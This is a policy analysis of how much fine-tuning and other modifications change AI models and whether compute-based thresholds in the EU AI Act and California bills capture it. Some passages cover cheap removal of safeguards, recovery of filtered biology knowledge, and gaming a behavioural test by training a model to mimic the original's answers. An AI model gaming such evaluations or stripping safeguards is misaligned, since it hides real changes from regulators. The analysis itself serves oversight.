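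Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) got a similar result in *LIMO*, where a model fine-tuned on 817 examples scored 57.1% on AIME. Earlier models fine-tuned on about 100 times as much data had reached 6.5%. Ye and colleagues argue that the mathematics was already in the base model and that the examples only demonstrated how to use it. That is plausible, but fine-tuning on worked solutions can't prove it, because the solutions, which in s1 came from a stronger model, might also teach something new.

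*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence that the skill was latent. The researchers froze all 7.6 billion weights of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and used reinforcement learning to train just 13 new numbers, which shift the existing weights in fixed directions. The model's score on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, rose from 76% to 91%. The 13 numbers take up 26 bytes, about as much as a short phrase. That seems too little to hold a method for solving word problems, so nearly all of the skill must have been in the model already.

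The 15-point gain may be overstated. Another table in the same paper uses a GSM8K baseline of 88.2% for the same model, measured by other researchers, which would reduce the gain to under four points. The gain is clearer on harder tests. Training 13 parameters raised the average across six mathematics benchmarks from 40.3% to 50.1%, while training all the weights raised it to 55.2%. Morris and colleagues note that Qwen models' pretraining data may have included similar problems.

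Training so few parameters doesn't reduce compute in proportion, because every answer still has to run through the whole model. The GSM8K run generated about 90,000 answers. If every answer had reached the 4,096-token limit, generating them and training on them would have taken about 1.7 × 10^19 FLOP, or 0.002% of the base model's training compute. The true figure is probably much lower. Such runs can also be very cheap. In *Tina*, Wang, Asilis and colleagues (2025) brought a 1.5-billion-parameter model to 43.3% on AIME 2024 for $9, including testing.

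### Whether reinforcement learning adds new skills

Giving the base model many attempts at a problem can show whether a skill was latent before fine-tuning. If the base model solves the problem once in 100 tries and the fine-tuned model solves it every time, fine-tuning has made an existing skill reliable.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models trained by reinforcement learning with their base models on mathematics, coding and visual problems. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems within 128 attempts than its trained version did. To rule out lucky guesses, the team read correct answers to the hardest problems and found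 that most contained valid reasoning. They also found that distillation, by contrast, can give a model new ways of reasoning.

The models in that study had seen a lot of mathematics in pretraining, which makes it hard to tell what reinforcement learning can do for an unfamiliar task. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by training small models from scratch on 10 billion tokens of artificial arithmetic problems, so they knew exactly what each model had seen. The problems took 2 to 10 steps to solve. Reinforcement learning on problems of 11 to 14 steps let the models solve some that the base model could not solve in 128 attempts. Reinforcement learning on easier problems only made existing skills more reliable.

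A second experiment varied the share of pretraining data containing problems set in a particular context. At 0% or 0.1%, reinforcement learning failed to carry the models' skills over to that context. At 1%, it succeeded, even on the hardest problems. A base model therefore needs some, though surprisingly little, exposure to a subject.

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied chess models with up to 1 billion parameters. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it sometimes brought out correct moves that had been almost absent, though it also strengthened some wrong ones.

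The base model seems to determine much of what a modification can achieve. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) compares reinforcement learning runs that different groups did on the same two base models, and reports that independent runs tend to improve performance on the same problems. Shen and colleagues found that a base model's pretraining loss predicts its performance after reinforcement learning, and that models pretrained for longer improve faster with the same amount of reinforcement learning.

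This complicates the one-third test. If a company applies the same reinforcement learning run to two base models, the one with more pretraining will probably improve faster, but the run will be a smaller fraction of its training compute. The larger change would then score lower on the test. The evidence comes from small models, with a partial check on a 1-billion-parameter mathematics model, so it is uncertain how far this applies at 10^25 FLOP.

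### Skills missing from the pretraining data

Compute is a better guide to how much a model has changed when a modifier has to teach it something it never learned. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes attempts to add basic retrieval and reasoning skills after pretraining. Fine-tuning the whole model failed unless it lasted about as long as pretraining. A modification on that scale would use around 100% of the base model's training compute, well over one third.

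*Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) offers a possible explanation. In its simplified mathematical model of training, a feature with zero strength at the end of pretraining stays at zero through all later training, so fine-tuning can only rework existing features. In a real network, few features are likely to be at exactly zero, which would fit Zhang and colleagues' finding that 1% exposure was enough.

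In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether fine-tuning could restore knowledge that had been filtered out of a model's training data. They removed text on biology topics that could be misused, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. The filtered models substantially resisted relearning the knowledge through 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens of fine-tuning, over ten times more than models that had only been trained afterwards to suppress it. They could still use the information when a prompt supplied it.

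That fine-tuning took about 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP by the formula, close to the amount that nearly doubled s1's score on AIME. It was a far larger share of the base model's training compute, at 0.055% compared with 0.0003% for s1. The s1 team drew on mathematics that Qwen had already learned, whereas O'Brien and colleagues were trying to add knowledge that their models lacked.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, show that a FLOP total reveals little about what a model has learned. They removed medical content, token by token, from the training data of a 1.8-billion-parameter model. A model trained on unfiltered data could predict medical text as well as the filtered one with 1/7,000 of the compute. Filtering did not lower the model's training compute, and it did little harm outside medicine.

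A small amount of fine-tuning can sometimes restore what data filtering removed. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) left one group of proteins out of the training data for models that predict protein sequences. Fine-tuning restored the lost performance. This took 1.4 to 2.4 × 10^19 FLOP for a model with 3 billion parameters, or about 0.25–0.4% of its pretraining compute, and about 0.1–0.16% for a model with 150 million parameters.

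The two results may differ because O'Brien and colleagues stopped at a smaller share of the base model's training, or because predicting protein sequences is unlike recalling facts. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) makes the strongest version of the argument, that no amount of post-training can bring out a capability the model never acquired in pretraining. Maiwald and colleagues' result counts against that version either way. A model that has learned a lot about related things may need only a little training to fill a gap.

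Continued pretraining on a new subject falls between these extremes and can prepare a model for later stages. *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that continued pretraining on biology texts made both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning more effective, with the largest gains after reinforcement learning on unfamiliar kinds of task. Cursor found something similar with code.

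### Narrow gains and losses elsewhere

Small modifications can also make a model worse at tasks the modifier wasn't trying to change. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) reports that fine-tuning models on new facts lowered their instruction-following scores by about 8 to 15 points. Mathematics and coding scores also fell, but general knowledge hardly changed. The more a skill had improved during the original post-training, the more of it the models lost (the correlation was about 0.9). Fine-tuning on one narrow subject had moved the models' overall behaviour back towards what it was before post-training.

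This pattern makes sense if the original developer's post-training was itself a small change. Fine-tuning on a few million tokens may be enough to undo post-training of a similar size, while leaving what the model learned from trillions of tokens of pretraining mostly intact. Removing a model's safeguards also takes very little compute, and O'Brien and colleagues note that ordinary fine-tuning for harmless purposes can weaken them by accident.

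How much a model forgets also depends on how its developer trained the base model. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports that a training method that makes a model less sensitive to small changes in its weights reduced forgetting by 31% after fine-tuning on mathematics. The paper also cites evidence that, past a certain point, more pretraining improves the base model but makes the fine-tuned one worse. A fine-tuned model with a higher cumulative compute count can therefore perform worse than one with a lower count.

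### Testing the worst case before release

A company that publishes a model's weights can't take them back, so it has reason to find out beforehand what others could turn the model into. OpenAI tested this before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, by fine-tuning it to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). The researchers assumed an attacker with technical skill, good training software and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing.

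In biology, scores rose substantially on many tests, partly because the model no longer refused to answer and partly because of real improvement. The modified model beat OpenAI's closed model o3 by one point on one of the company's own tests and scored below it on the rest. The two scored about the same on a set of outside tests. In cybersecurity, the gains were within the margin of error, and the modified model still failed every task in the hardest environments unless it had hints. OpenAI concluded in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that the modified versions did not reach "High" capability, the level at which its safety framework requires stronger safeguards.

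At $4 an hour for an H100 and 34% utilisation, an attacker with $1 million could afford about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly 30,000 times the compute of the s1 run. This figure is a limit on the imagined attacker, not a measure of what OpenAI spent. Yet s1 improved far more on its target than gpt-oss did in cybersecurity. Wallace and colleagues give a good reason for the weak cybersecurity result: OpenAI had already put gpt-oss through extensive reinforcement learning on general skills, so there was little left to gain from a small amount of further training. The first company to fine-tune a raw base model may change it a great deal, and the next may get much less for the same compute.

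The study is a limited test of the worst case. Wallace and colleagues used fairly little training data and did not fine-tune the rival open-weight models used for comparison. They also acknowledge that adding back material filtered out of the pretraining data might have raised the scores further. The study covers one model from 2025, so its reassuring result does not extend to the stronger open-weight models released since.

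The method, worst-case testing under fine-tuning, has lasted better than the result. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls it a necessary step before an open-weight release, because the developer has to consider the many versions others might make as well as the one it publishes.

Such tests also matter for deciding who should be responsible for a small modification. The Commission chose the one-third test partly because an original provider could not reasonably foresee how so large a change would affect systemic risk. If a small change mostly brings out skills the base model already has, the original provider can look for them before release, and is better placed to do so than a modifier with a few chips. But it can't foresee every loss or change in behaviour that someone else's data might cause.

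### What the compute of a modification reveals

The table puts the main results in order of compute, with Cursor's Composer 2 for comparison.

| Modification | Share of the base's compute | Result |
|---|---|---|
| s1: 1,000 reasoning examples | 0.0003% | AIME 2024 score up from 26.7% to 50.0% |
| Morris and colleagues: 13 parameters | Under about 0.002% | Average on six mathematics tests up from 40.3% to 50.1% |
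| O'Brien and colleagues: restoring filtered knowledge | 0.055% | Substantial resistance |
| Tay and colleagues: UL2R | 0.16% | As good as about 2.3 times the compute |
| Maiwald and colleagues: restoring a filtered capability | 0.25–0.4% | Lost performance restored |
| *Physics of Language Models*: teaching missing basic skills | About 100% | Fine-tuning fails unless it is about this long |
| Composer 2 | About 300% | Clear gain on Terminal-Bench, little change on SWE-bench Multilingual |

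The tests differ too much for a precise comparison, but compute clearly doesn't predict the size of the change. The largest modification that worked with little compute was Maiwald and colleagues', at 0.4%. It would have needed about 80 times as much compute to reach one third.

Compute tracks how much new material a modifier could have taught the model. Adding a missing basic skill seems to take training on the scale of pretraining. A modifier who has used a third of the base model's compute, which is the EU's threshold, could have added a great deal and has probably changed the model substantially. But compute is a poor guide to whether the modifier has made a latent skill reliable, filled a gap close to what the model already knows, or damaged its other behaviour. These changes may also be substantial, yet they can take less than a hundredth of the threshold, and the quality of a few hundred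 examples can matter more than the number of operations.

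## Where to draw the line between a modified and a new model

Compute poorly predicts the effect of a small modification, but regulators still have to decide when a modified model counts as a new one. Lawmakers and researchers have proposed several thresholds, all based on compute. The table shows each threshold as a share of the base model's training compute, for two large base models.

| Proposal | Base of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP | Base of 10^27 FLOP |
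|---|---|---|
| AI Office draft, April 2025 | 2.8% | 0.3% |
| Pistillo and Villalobos | 15% | 15% |
| SB 1047, earlier amendment | 25% | 25% |
| SB 1047, final version | 25% | 3% |
| European Commission, July 2025 | 33% | 33% |

The AI Office's draft and the final version of SB 1047 used fixed amounts of compute, which become a smaller share of the base model's compute as that model grows. Pistillo and Villalobos wanted their threshold to determine when fine-tuning compute should count toward the model's total, while the other thresholds help decide who is responsible for the modified model. But all of them assume that a modification above the threshold changes the model enough to matter.

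### How Pistillo and Villalobos reached 15%

Pistillo and Villalobos wanted to separate ordinary fine-tuning from "disguised model retraining". They put the line at the smallest amount of extra compute that would measurably improve a model's general ability, with loss as the measure of ability. Their working fits in a footnote:

1. The loss in their data has a standard deviation of about 1%.
2. To be 95% certain that an improvement is real, they want a fall of about two standard deviations, or 2%.
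3. Loss falls in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.15, so a 2% fall takes 0.98^(−1/0.15) = 1.144 times the compute.
4. That is 14.4% more, which they round up to 15% to avoid false positives.

The data and the exponent come from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), often known as the Chinchilla paper after the model it introduced. Its researchers fitted this formula to the loss L of several hundred models:

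L = E + A / P^α + B / D^β

P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is not fully predictable. The other two terms are the reducible loss, which a developer can lower with a larger model or more data. If the developer splits a compute budget C optimally between model size and data, both terms shrink in proportion to C^(−αβ/(α+β)). With the published values α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, αβ/(α+β) is 0.154, which is presumably where the 0.15 comes from.

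That exponent describes only the reducible loss, but Pistillo and Villalobos apply it to the whole. E does not shrink, so a 2% fall in the whole loss requires a much larger fall in the reducible part. For a model with a loss of 2.0, and the published E of 1.69, the calculation should be:

- Reducible loss before: 2.0 − 1.69 = 0.31
- Reducible loss after a 2% fall in the whole: 1.96 − 1.69 = 0.27
- Compute needed: (0.31 / 0.27)^(1/0.154) ≈ 2.5 times the original

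The developer would therefore need about 150% more compute, ten times the increase that Pistillo and Villalobos calculated.

The published constants also have problems. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points and found that the original fitting program had stopped too early. Their fit gives an E of 1.82 and an exponent of 0.178, which means that lowering the loss by 2% from 2.0 takes about 4 times the compute. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) gets the same exponent from the data but reports that more flexible methods fit better than the formula. Both multiples are therefore rough, but neither is close to 1.144.

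The multiple is also larger for a better base model, because it has less reducible loss left. For a model trained compute-optimally with 10^25 FLOP, cutting the loss by 2% takes about 7 times the compute with the published constants and about 18 times with the refitted ones.

The derivation has a second problem, which works in the opposite direction. The 1% presumably describes the scatter among separately trained models. A modifier can measure the same model's loss on the same text before and after the change, and would notice a difference far smaller than 2%. The two errors partly cancel, so 15% could still be a reasonable line, but this derivation gives no reason to think so.

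Pistillo and Villalobos also reproduce results for three families of fine-tuned models, Bloomz, Flan and Minerva. Fine-tuning used less than 10% of the base model's compute in all three families, and Pistillo and Villalobos describe its effect on narrow tasks as potentially significant. They consider this compatible with a 15% line because they care about new general abilities, which they think fine-tuning rarely creates.

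### What an added third buys

The same curve shows how much a given amount of extra compute should improve a model. The table uses the published constants and a starting loss of 2.0, and assumes the developer uses the extra compute optimally.

| Extra compute | Fall in reducible loss | Fall in whole loss |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 2.1% | 0.3% |
| 25% | 3.4% | 0.5% |
| One third | 4.3% | 0.7% |
| 150% | 13% | 2.0% |

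None of the proposed fractions is close to the 2% that Pistillo and Villalobos wanted. Adding a third more compute is worth roughly twice as much as adding 15%, but the value doesn't jump at any point between them, so that range has no natural place for a line.

Extra compute reduces loss most when it is used both to enlarge the model and to train it for longer. Most modifiers keep the model's size, so they can reduce only the last term of the formula, B / D^β. If the base model had the best balance of size and data, this makes little difference, because a third more compute then lowers the reducible loss by 4.2% instead of 4.3%.

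It matters more for today's models. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the best training balance is about 20 tokens per parameter, but developers train some models far beyond this to get a small model that is cheap to run. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B was trained on about 1,200 tokens per parameter. With the refitted constants, its small size accounts for 0.140 of its loss and its limited data for only 0.030. A third more training would lower the reducible loss by 1.7% and the total loss by 0.15%.

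Even unlimited further training would remove only that 0.030, which is 1.5% of the total loss. By this formula, a 2% reduction would therefore require enlarging Qwen2.5-14B. With the published constants, a 2% reduction would be possible without enlarging the model, but would take 17 times as many tokens as Alibaba used. These figures are only illustrative, because Qwen's training data and tokenizer differ from those in the Chinchilla experiments.

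The type of data also changes the answer. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) fitted the same formula to models trained on code and found an E of only 0.22. A second formula, which fits slightly better, has no permanent floor. For a model with 1 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens, a 2% fall in loss would take 67% more tokens under the first formula and 55% more under the second. A regulator who wanted to draw the line at a 2% fall would need different fractions for code and for ordinary text.

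All these formulas describe more training on the same kind of data, in one planned run. They fit the case that worried Pistillo and Villalobos, in which a developer continues general training and calls it fine-tuning. They don't cover training an English model on Korean, which could greatly reduce the loss on Korean text while the loss on English text stays the same or rises.

### The evidence for one third and for 3 × 10^25

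The European Commission (2025) bases its one-third criterion on an "expectation" of significant change and gives no data. This expectation seems to have had little influence on the number, because three months earlier the AI Office had given almost the same reason for a draft threshold that was 800 times lower for the base model in the running example.

Both expectations can be correct only if significant changes begin far below one third, in which case the July threshold misses many of them. In April, the AI Office assumed that no downstream modification had yet significantly changed a model's systemic risk, so it wasn't generalising from known cases either.

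The threshold makes more sense as a decision about how many companies to regulate, which is closer to how the European Commission presents it in its General FAQ. A regulator can legitimately aim to spare most modifiers without knowing exactly where models start to change. But defending the threshold on those grounds would be clearer than presenting it as the point at which a model becomes significantly different.

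Under an earlier amendment to SB 1047, quoted in thezvi's blog post *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, a model stopped being a derivative once someone had fine-tuned it with more than 25% of the original's compute. thezvi suggested stating that "fine-tuning" included further pretraining, since a developer could otherwise have disputed what the word covered. The final text replaced the percentage with a fixed 3 × 10^25 operations. That is at most 30% of a covered base model's compute, and it equals Pistillo and Villalobos's 15% for a base model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations.

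The advantage of a fixed amount is that modifiers need to know only their own compute. The *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* notes that the developer of an open model may already have fine-tuned it by an unknown amount before release. The amendments therefore made clear that modifiers would have duties only if they had used all 3 × 10^25 operations themselves. No agency could change the $10 million minimum, so small fine-tunes would stay exempt permanently.

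### Measuring the change directly

To find out whether a model has changed, a regulator could test it before and after the modification. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes two ways to make this comparison.

One method compares the models' capability profiles. A set of tests gives each model a level in each of four broad cognitive domains, based on the difficulty of the tasks it can manage. The distance between the original and the modified model is the sum of the changes in the four levels, counting both gains and losses as positive. Suppose a fine-tune raises one level from 3.0 to 3.4, and a later fine-tune raises that level to 3.6 and another from 2.0 to 2.5. The first fine-tune adds a distance of 0.4 and the second adds 0.7, so the distance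 from the original to the final model is 1.1.

Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer this measure because successive changes in the same direction add up. They also consider using only the largest change in any one level. In the example, this alternative would give 0.4 and 0.5 for the two steps but 0.6 overall, so it would be less useful for tracking a series of small modifications. However, adding up the changes doesn't distinguish losses from gains. A compressed model that has lost 0.5 in two domains gets the same distance as a model that has gained 0.5 in both, and a regulator worried about dangerous capabilities would want to know which had happened.

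The other comparison looks at answers to individual multiple-choice questions. It uses CAPA (Chance Adjusted Probability Agreement), which measures how much two models agree beyond what their accuracy alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

To get the observed agreement, the tester multiplies the probabilities that the two models give to each option, adds up the products for each question and averages over all questions. The expected agreement is what two unrelated models would score if they had the same average probabilities of a correct answer as the pair being tested. If both models give the right answer an average probability of 70% on four-option questions, the expected agreement is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 / 3, or 0.52. An observed agreement of 0.88 would then give a κ of (0.88 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or 0.75.

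A κ of 1 means that both models always give the same answer 100% probability. A model that spreads probability over several answers therefore scores below 1 even against an identical copy, which complicates a before-and-after test. For example, a model that gives 70% to the right answer and 10% to each of three wrong answers, on every question, has a κ of 0 against an identical copy. A regulator would have to use the original model's score against itself as the baseline, or use the simpler version of CAPA, which compares only the answer each model chooses.

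The two comparisons can disagree. If a modified model gets different questions right but its overall levels stay the same, its answers change but its profile does not. A modified model may also answer every easy question as before and improve sharply on the hardest ones, which changes the profile more than the average agreement. Pacchiardi and colleagues favour profiles because the AI Act defines general-purpose models by their breadth, and because a companion study proposes the same tests for deciding whether a model is general-purpose.

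Neither measure covers a model's propensities, meaning what it tends to do rather than what it can do. Fine-tuning that removes a model's safeguards could make it more dangerous without changing its capability profile. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest adding a propensity profile but leave that to future work.

### Calibrating compute against behaviour

Testing every modified model would take effort, so Pacchiardi and colleagues also consider proxies. These include the compute, the cost, the amount and variety of data, and measures of how strongly the modifier altered the weights. They would use a proxy only after experiments had shown that it predicts the change in behaviour. Their protocol has five steps:

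1. Choose a method of modification, such as fine-tuning a small set of added weights, and list the quantities that describe it.
2. Design experiments that vary those quantities systematically.
3. Run the experiments on several models.
4. Measure how far each model's capability profile moves.
5. If one quantity, or a combination, predicts the movement well enough, convert the chosen limit on profile distance into a limit on that quantity.

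The protocol treats each method separately because the same amount of compute changes a model more with some methods than with others. It also covers changes that compute doesn't measure, such as quantisation, which stores the weights with fewer digits and involves no training. The relevant quantity for quantisation is the number of bits, so the proposed test is to compress several models to 8, 6 and 4 bits and see how their profiles change.

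Such experiments can be cheap on small models. For a model with 1 billion parameters and 1 trillion training tokens, a third of the base's compute is 2 × 10^21 FLOP. A hundred fine-tunes, each using no more than that, would take at most 2 × 10^23 FLOP, or about $140,000 at the price Heim and Koessler assumed. It is less clear whether the results would hold for models thousands of times larger.

The fine-tuning studies in the previous section are an informal substitute for steps 2 to 4, and in those studies compute was a poor predictor of the size of the change. However, they used different tests and mostly measured the skill the modifier was trying to improve. A profile covering four broad domains might hardly change after a fine-tune like s1, which trained a model on 1,000 worked problems. Compute could therefore predict broad change better than narrow gains.

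Pacchiardi and colleagues set no threshold for any of their measures. They regard setting one as a policy choice, which they say may require data they do not have on how many modified models each threshold would cover. They also think the extent of the change should count regardless of how the modification came about. The Commission's one-third test, by contrast, applies only to modifications made by someone other than the original developer.

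### Ease of checking, cost and gaming

Compute is much easier to check than behaviour. The AI Office wrote in its draft that benchmarks were still "too immature" to classify general-purpose models reliably, and that it wanted a criterion companies could easily apply to themselves. However, a threshold set as a fraction of the base model's compute depends on a figure that is often uncertain. A behavioural test avoids this problem because it requires access to both models but no information about how they were trained.

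The computing cost of a test is small. Running ten thousand questions with 2,000 tokens each on a 100-billion-parameter model takes about 4 × 10^18 FLOP. That would cost about $3 at Heim and Koessler's price, or $30 if generating answers is ten times less efficient than training. Most of the expense is in staff time, in writing good questions and in keeping them secret. Pacchiardi and colleagues call the burden moderate. If the original provider published its model's profile, each modifier would only have to test its own version, which would help small firms most.

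Companies could game either kind of rule. With a compute line, a company can stop just below it or choose a method that achieves more per operation. With a behavioural line, a company could avoid duties by training the modified model to answer the test questions as the original does. Keeping the questions secret, or having an independent laboratory run the tests, would make this harder.

The behavioural test should in principle be more accurate, since it measures what the rule is about. But until someone measures how much an unchanged model's profile varies between tests, and how much ordinary fine-tuning changes it, a limit on profile distance would be as arbitrary as the one-third threshold.

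### A compute trigger followed by a test

A regulator could combine the two by using compute to decide which models need a test. A modifier that used more than, say, 1% of the base's compute would run a standard test, and would become a provider only if the profile had moved by more than a set distance. In the running example, 1% is 8 × 10^22 FLOP, or about $56,000 of computing, so the test would add little to the project's cost. For small bases, 1% of the compute can cost under $1,000, so the rule would also need a fixed minimum to exempt hobbyists.

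Above one third, the current presumption could stay, but a company could use the same test to show that its model had barely changed. The Commission's guidelines already allow that argument but lack an agreed test and distance.

This design would excuse companies that used a lot of compute to little effect, but it can't catch a modification that never reaches the trigger. Most of the striking results from small fine-tunes took less than 1% of the base model's compute. Lowering the trigger to 0.1% would bring in Google's UL2R experiment but not s1, and a trigger low enough to include s1 would require tests from almost everyone who fine-tunes a model.

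Modifications that take so little compute need a trigger other than compute. A regulator could test the most widely used derivatives, regardless of how much compute they took, and require original providers to do worst-case fine-tuning before release, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Requiring such fine-tuning would cover many derivatives with one set of tests.

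## Training split across stages, companies and releases

A compute trigger works only if the rule adds up the right training runs. Developers often train a model in stages, build on another company's model, or release a slightly changed model every few weeks. A rule that counts each run separately can miss a large total, even if nobody meant to hide it. Drafters have to decide which runs to count together, and the people checking compliance need records of those runs.

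### A second stage by the same developer

In the simplest case Pistillo and Villalobos describe, a developer has a Model A below the compute threshold and wants a more capable model. If it trains a new Model B from scratch with enough compute to exceed the threshold, the law applies to Model B. It can instead fine-tune Model A on general-purpose data, using less compute than the threshold, but enough that the two stages together exceed it. The fine-tuned model may be about as capable as Model B, but a rule that applies to each training run separately doesn't cover it.

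Executive Order 14110 did not mention fine-tuning, so it left open whether fine-tuning compute counts. SB 1047 counted fine-tuning only if the base was already a covered model, which left a gap. The EU's use of the word "cumulative" closes most of that gap, though Pistillo and Villalobos were unsure whether it covered all fine-tuning or only fine-tuning above some level. The European Commission has since said that any compute directly contributing to weight updates counts.

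Their own proposal was to count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original compute, "in one instance or in the aggregate". Ten rounds of fine-tuning that each add 10% to the total so far would multiply it by 2.6, although no single round adds 15%. With the aggregate wording, the second round passes the limit. The proposal doesn't specify whether to add together rounds by different developers.

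A second stage of training is easy to recognise from the first loss value in the training log. An untrained model guesses almost evenly among all the tokens in its vocabulary, so with 100,000 tokens its loss starts near ln(100,000), or about 11.5. A run that continues from a trained model starts much lower, perhaps around 2. A checker who sees such a low starting loss can ask for the records of the earlier training.

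### Four companies in a row

The EU adds up everything that one provider does to its model. For independent modifiers, it instead uses the one-third test, which compares each modification with "the original model". The Commission does not explain what that term means when the base is itself a derivative.

Suppose a base model took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Four independent companies modify it in turn, each starting from the previous company's weights and adding 33% of the compute already used to train the model it received. The table gives compute in units of 10^24 FLOP.

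| Company | Received | Added | New total | Added ÷ received | Added ÷ first base | All additions so far ÷ first base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.30 | 1.09 | 4.39 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 4.39 | 1.45 | 5.84 | 33% | 44% | 77% |
| 3 | 5.84 | 1.93 | 7.76 | 33% | 58% | 135% |
| 4 | 7.76 | 2.56 | 10.33 | 33% | 78% | 213% |

Training the last model took about 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP in total, which is above the systemic-risk threshold. No company added as much as a third of the compute already used to train the model it received, so none is a provider by the compute criterion. A single modification in this gap cannot bring the total above 1.33 × 10^25 FLOP, but a chain of modifications has no such limit. A fifth company adding another 33% would bring the total to 1.37 × 10^25 FLOP.

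If the regulator measures every step against the first base model, companies 2, 3 and 4 become providers, and company 4 has to notify the Commission. Adding all the later steps together gives the same result here. The two methods give different results when the steps are small. If ten companies each add 5% of the first base model's compute, none of them passes one third alone, but their combined total passes it with the seventh company.

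If all the training is added together, someone who tuned company 4's model with 10^20 FLOP would inherit the whole 213% and become a provider because of other people's work. A drafter could avoid this by restarting the count whenever somebody becomes a provider and documents all the training since the last documented model. Company 2 would then become a provider at 77%, and the count would restart from 5.84 × 10^24. Company 3 would stay below one third. Company 4 would become a provider because its training and company 3's add up to 77% of the new starting point. It would also have to notify.

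This rule also needs a minimum contribution. After company 1's training, the additions are only 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP short of one third of the first base's compute. That much compute costs about $8,000 at Heim and Koessler's price, and the next company to spend it would become a provider mainly because of company 1's training. The rule could exempt anyone who adds less than, say, 5% themselves, while still counting their compute toward the next company's total.

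The AI Office proposed a simpler solution in its April 2025 draft, which made a modifier responsible if the base model and the modification together exceeded 10^25 FLOP. That rule would have covered company 4. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an industry submission in the German parliament's lobby register, asked the AI Office to remove the clause. It objected that modifiers may not know the base model's compute, that a small company could become responsible by making a tiny change to a model just below the threshold, and that companies might skip minor safety improvements to stay below the threshold.

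The first objection is weak, because the draft covered only modifiers who knew the base's compute or could reasonably be expected to know it. The second is stronger, because with a base of 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, a modification costing under $80,000 would have given the modifier all the duties of a systemic-risk provider. A clause that only required the modifier to tell the Commission about the model would avoid most of that burden. Erben and colleagues also recommend notification once it is reasonably certain that the original training and another provider's additions will together exceed the threshold, but they don't specify which company should notify.

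The records must include every training stage. If company 4 knows only the name and compute of the first base, it will calculate a ratio of 78% and a total of 5.9 × 10^24 FLOP, and conclude that it is the provider of an ordinary model. With the full history, it will calculate a ratio of 33% and a total above the threshold. A checker can find missing stages by comparing each company's starting total with the previous company's final total.

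California's SB 53 has a related wording problem. The total for a frontier model includes the original training run and later modifications that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". If every figure in the chain were ten times larger, the last model would pass 10^26. Read literally, though, the definition would let company 4 count the original run and its own work, which come to 5.9 × 10^25, and leave out the three companies in between. A court would probably count every company's compute, because the law lists what the total "shall include" without limiting it to those items. Changing "the developer applies" to "anyone has applied" would remove the doubt.

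### Many releases by one company

The same thing can happen when one company releases many small updates. Suppose it starts from someone else's model, trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, and every month releases a new version that trains the previous one for another 3 × 10^23 FLOP. Each update adds only 5% of the original compute, but together the updates pass one third of it at the seventh release, and the model's total passes 10^25 FLOP at the fourteenth.

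The one-third criterion refers to "the modification" in the singular, and the Commission doesn't say whether each release counts as a separate modification. The better reading is to compare the version now on the market with the model the company started from and count all the training in between. The Commission's reason for the test is that the model has changed, and the amount of change doesn't depend on the number of releases. Orrick advises downstream companies to track their modifications continuously in case the changes add up to a new model.

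The guidelines don't clearly require a company to add up the compute of its successive modifications. The duty to monitor compute throughout a model's lifecycle applies to providers, so a company below the one-third threshold has no explicit duty to keep the running total that would show when it becomes a provider. A drafter could close this gap by defining the modification as all training the same company has added since the original model. The company would then need a version log recording each release's compute and starting checkpoint.

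Exemptions for small amounts of compute can create the same problem. Erben and colleagues would let developers skip detailed tracking of operations that "cumulatively" use less than 20% of total training compute, so a developer could not exempt many small operations one by one. But if the allowance restarted with each release or each company, a model's training compute could grow by 24% four times, reaching 2.4 times the original amount, and every addition would qualify because it would be only 19% of the new total. The rule therefore has to specify which stages share the allowance.

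For continuously trained models, Erben and colleagues suggest that developers notify when they commit to a schedule that will pass the threshold within a set period. If that period were one year, the company in this example would have to notify after its second release, assuming it were already a provider. Its total would be 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP by then, and another twelve months would bring it to 1.02 × 10^25.

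### Affiliates, contractors and partners

A developer can also pay another company to do the second stage. The European Commission treats work done "on behalf of the provider" as part of the same model, so a contractor's training counts toward the developer's total. If an independent company did the same training, there could be nobody clearly responsible for notifying the Commission.

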